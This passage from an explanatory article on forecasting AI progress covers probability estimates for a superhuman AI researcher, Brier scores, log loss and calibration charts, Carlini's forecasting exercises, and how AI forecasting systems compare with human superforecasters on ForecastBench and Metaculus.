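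The weighted average is 55%, and in this case the geometric mean of the odds is the same. The November forecasts are conditional on no deliberate slowdown. If the reader thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown, and a 15% chance of a SAR if one happens, the overall probability becomes 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 15%, or 45%.

Other defensible choices change the estimate considerably. It is 31% with equal weights, a likelihood ratio of 1.3, readings of 65% for the November forecasts and a 35% chance of a slowdown. It is 64% if the reader leaves out the pilot study and uses a likelihood ratio of 3, readings of 80% and a 15% chance of a slowdown. The reader could therefore report 45%, with a range of about 30% to 65%.

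All the recent forecasts come from a small circle of people who follow AI closely and read one another's work. Sceptics such as Naam and Brooks have argued against fast progress but haven't given a probability for this question, so the range and the average leave out their views. A reader who finds their arguments persuasive has reason to choose a probability below 45%.

Forecasters who build models face a similar problem, because a model can't account for mistakes its builders haven't noticed. In August, Halstead's version gave a 70% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Lifland and colleagues report that Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for unknown errors. Less than three months later, they moved all their forecasts earlier because of new evidence. Unknown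 errors are a reason to widen a range at both ends, and treating them only as a reason for later dates assumes that the forecaster knows their direction.

### Do forecasts change people's minds?

Few people do anything like this calculation, and there is some evidence that the date in a forecast hardly affects them. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by a certain year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no date.

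According to the study abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), the earlier dates generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs. Nor did they raise support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three texts raised concern about unemployment from technology but didn't change policy preferences.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) also reports that 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than the nearer dates. The result may also be due to chance, because finding a significant effect in only one of the three groups doesn't prove that the groups differ.

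The participants' reaction may have been reasonable. They read one short text that gave a date without a probability or a track record, and someone who expects to see alarming predictions about AI whether or not they are warranted has little reason to respond to another. The study didn't test how credible participants found the experts. It also measured worry and policy views more than beliefs about what AI will be able to do, and a person can accept an early date without wanting a new policy.

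### The Brier score

A forecaster can't tell whether their method works without keeping score. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
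|---|---|---|
| 90% | Happened | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 70% | Didn't happen | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 60% | Happened | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| 20% | Didn't happen | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.175 |

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so this forecaster did somewhat better. The one confident mistake accounts for 70% of the total.

Forecasters can expect the best score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so, and a worse score of 0.30 if they round up to 100% to sound decisive.

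Small samples make the score unreliable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten forecasts at 80% has an 11% chance of getting all ten right, which scores 0.04, and a 12% chance of missing at least four, which scores 0.28 or worse. Comparing good forecasters takes far more questions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used 1,417 questions to build a test that could detect differences of 0.004.

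A forecaster's score can depend as much on how the outcomes are judged as on luck. In January 2026 Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews the ten forecasts as of August 13. By then AI had clearly finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the year's mathematics olympiad, but had clearly not planned a wedding for 100 guests.

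Four of the ten were debatable. AI could perhaps organise a child's birthday party, but nobody had documented it doing so. It seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph, and had probably made a simple commercial-quality game. It had produced publishable mathematics, but perhaps not explained it well enough to count as writing the paper. If Cotra had settled all ten that day, her score could have ranged from 0.04 to 0.28, depending on how she judged those four.

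She judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but she did not automatically raise the probability she gave to more extreme events. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

### Reading a calibration chart

The Brier score combines two skills, knowing how confident to be and knowing which events are more likely. A calibration chart shows the first. It groups forecasts by stated probability and plots that probability along the bottom and the share of events that happened up the side. With perfect calibration, every point is on the diagonal. If events given a 90% chance happen only 70% of the time, that point falls below the diagonal, and if events given a 10% chance happen 30% of the time, that point falls above it. Both errors are overconfidence, so an overconfident person's points form a line flatter than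 the diagonal.

On a calibration plot, a point based on only ten forecasts can easily fall far from the diagonal by chance. If ten independent events each have an 80% chance, six to ten of them will happen 97% of the time, so a point at 60% isn't evidence of poor calibration. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about which tasks AI can do, by knowing that it succeeds at 30% of a set of tasks and saying 30% for every one.

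### Carlini's exercises

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini has built two exercises that let people test their judgement of AI. The older one, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), went online in August 2023. It shows people a question and asks how likely GPT-4 is to answer it correctly. The 28 questions range from naming the capital of France to chess moves, a restaurant bill and drawing the word "hello". Carlini warns that newer models behave very differently, so the game is no longer a guide to what AI can do, but it still tests whether people know the limits of their knowledge.

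The game uses log loss, which is harsher than the Brier score. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the player gave to the actual outcome. Always saying 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 per question. Giving the actual outcome a probability of one in a thousand gives a penalty of 6.9, which is ten times as large. Under the Brier score, it would be only four times as large.

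On Carlini's results page, the players' average loss was worse than a constant 50% guess would have scored on 26 of the 28 questions. The mean loss across all questions was 1.40, as bad as giving the true outcome a 25% chance every time. A few players who are certain and wrong can raise the average a lot, and Carlini looked for questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses. Even so, players could have limited their losses by staying near 50% on unfamiliar questions, and many evidently didn't.

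In the second exercise, *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked 30 questions about 2027 and 2030. Half were yes-or-no questions, and for the rest respondents gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Respondents could ask for an email each January from 2026 to 2030 reminding them of their answers.

Carlini (2025) showed that respondents' 90% ranges were too narrow before any of the outcomes were known. If a group's 90% ranges are well calibrated, about 90% of them should contain the true value. But when respondents were asked what share of competitors the best AI would beat in a programming contest, no value lay inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half of the respondents had to be wrong. Any of them could have avoided this by answering 0 to 100%. Carlini found similar overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expected AI to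 transform the world and among people who expected it to fizzle out.

Some answers were already wrong when people gave them. Several respondents put the top of their range for the programming contest below the halfway mark, which Carlini thinks OpenAI's o1 had probably passed already. Others' ranges for the price of using a model left out prices already on offer. Both mistakes come from not checking current results and prices before forecasting. Some people also gave answers that conflicted with each other. They expected AI companies to be worth tens of trillions of dollars but didn't expect AI to improve itself, which Carlini thought such a valuation would probably require.

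### The survey for 2026

The AI Digest survey described earlier now has a successor, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which collected predictions about benchmark scores, company revenue, AI's help to researchers and public opinion. It closed on January 25, 2026, and its questions run to the end of the year. Anyone can still practise by answering them before looking up the results, though they are much easier to answer in December than in January.

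The invitation also gives results for the project's own staff in the 2025 round. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. They did well on computer security, where AI beat most people's expectations, but each did worst on a question where he had expected AI to progress faster than it did.

According to the invitation, the 2025 respondents' accuracy on benchmarks "would naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030, their median date. The word "naively" matters because, as noted earlier, respondents who predicted later dates were just as accurate.

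Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calculates that the highest possible average score on the research problems in RE-Bench was about 1.82, yet some people forecast higher scores. Looking up the maximum score, the current score and the recent trend takes a few minutes and prevents such mistakes.

### Does training help?

There is good evidence that training helps people forecast political questions. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, tested a short course in probability and common biases during a four-year series of forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community. The course took less than an hour. People who took it had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than people who didn't, and practice also helped.

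That gain is modest, turning a score of 0.20 into about 0.18. The tournaments' questions were about world affairs and mostly resolved within a year, so it is uncertain whether the same course would improve forecasts of AI. Feedback is probably the hardest part to reproduce, because someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades to learn whether they were right, although they can get feedback the same day by forecasting what a new model can do.

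### Trying it on a model released this month

The fair trial described earlier, in which a translator tests AI on their own past work, can also serve as a version of Carlini's older exercise. Before starting, the translator writes down the AI's chance of success on each of about 20 tasks, including some that the last model failed.

In a made-up example, an accountant gets these results:

| Stated chance | Tasks | Successes | Share that succeeded |
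|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 60% | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 20% | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The accountant's forecasts add up to 13.4 expected successes, and the model had 15, so the overall estimate was only slightly low. But the accountant's Brier score was 0.28, worse than if they had said 50% every time. The model did about equally well on the tasks the accountant thought easy and the ones they thought nearly impossible. Forecasting 75% for every task would have scored 0.19.

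This accountant has a fair idea of how good the model is but no idea which tasks it can do, a common problem when abilities are jagged. To fix this, the accountant can work out what the three unexpected failures have in common, do the same for the three unexpected successes, and use the patterns to write down a forecast for 20 new tasks. Keeping the list for the next release also preserves a record of what the accountant thought impossible in December, before hindsight makes the successes look obvious.

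### AI forecasters as a check

People can also compare their forecasts with those of an AI forecasting system. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, says these systems usually combine an ordinary leading model with a program that takes it through a long research process. Using one is much like using a chatbot, but slower and more expensive.

Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament and found it no better than answering 50% every time. The main comparison since then has been *ForecastBench* (2024), which scores models, superforecasters and the public on questions about future events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the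 best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, later put the gap at 0.017.

By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which need more judgement than questions about economic or weather data. But the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for differences between the sets of questions.

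Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) raised that problem before the July results. It also quotes a superforecaster as saying that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, but both points are sound.

For market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated in August that 442 of the forecasters tested had scored worse than that price and that none had reliably beaten it. A system could therefore do well by copying the price, and if it matches the superforecasters on these questions, that may mean only that both stayed close to the market. *AIA Forecaster*, however, treats language models' forecasts as a useful addition to market prices, which is possible only if the forecasts contain some information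 that the prices lack.

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, with ten professional forecasters and a large number of bots answering the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 93% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. The four best individual forecasters in the 2026 results were still human. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so adding weak forecasts to a pool can make it worse.

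Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows one bot in first place on August 20 and two more in the top five. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he says he has changed his mind. He discloses that he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

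Claims of profits deserve more caution. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. Alexander believes it, and it may be true, but founders whose systems lost money have little reason to report it.

None of these results covers a question like when a SAR will arrive. The tests use events whose outcomes are known within months, and there is no record of AI forecasts about distant technology. An AI forecaster that searches the web will find the published forecasts by Lifland and colleagues and the expert panel. If it gives a similar date, it has probably read them, so the agreement adds little evidence.

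An AI forecaster's reasons are more useful than its number. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes both, with forecasts from three AI systems next to those of experts and the Metaculus community. Someone forecasting a SAR can make a similar comparison by writing down their own number first, then asking an AI for its estimate and for the best evidence against theirs. They can also ask the AI for the chance that a SAR will exist by the end of 2028 and, in a separate session, for the chance that it won't. The two answers should add up to 100%. If they are 40% and 45%, they fall 15 points short, and the AI's forecast is at least that imprecise.
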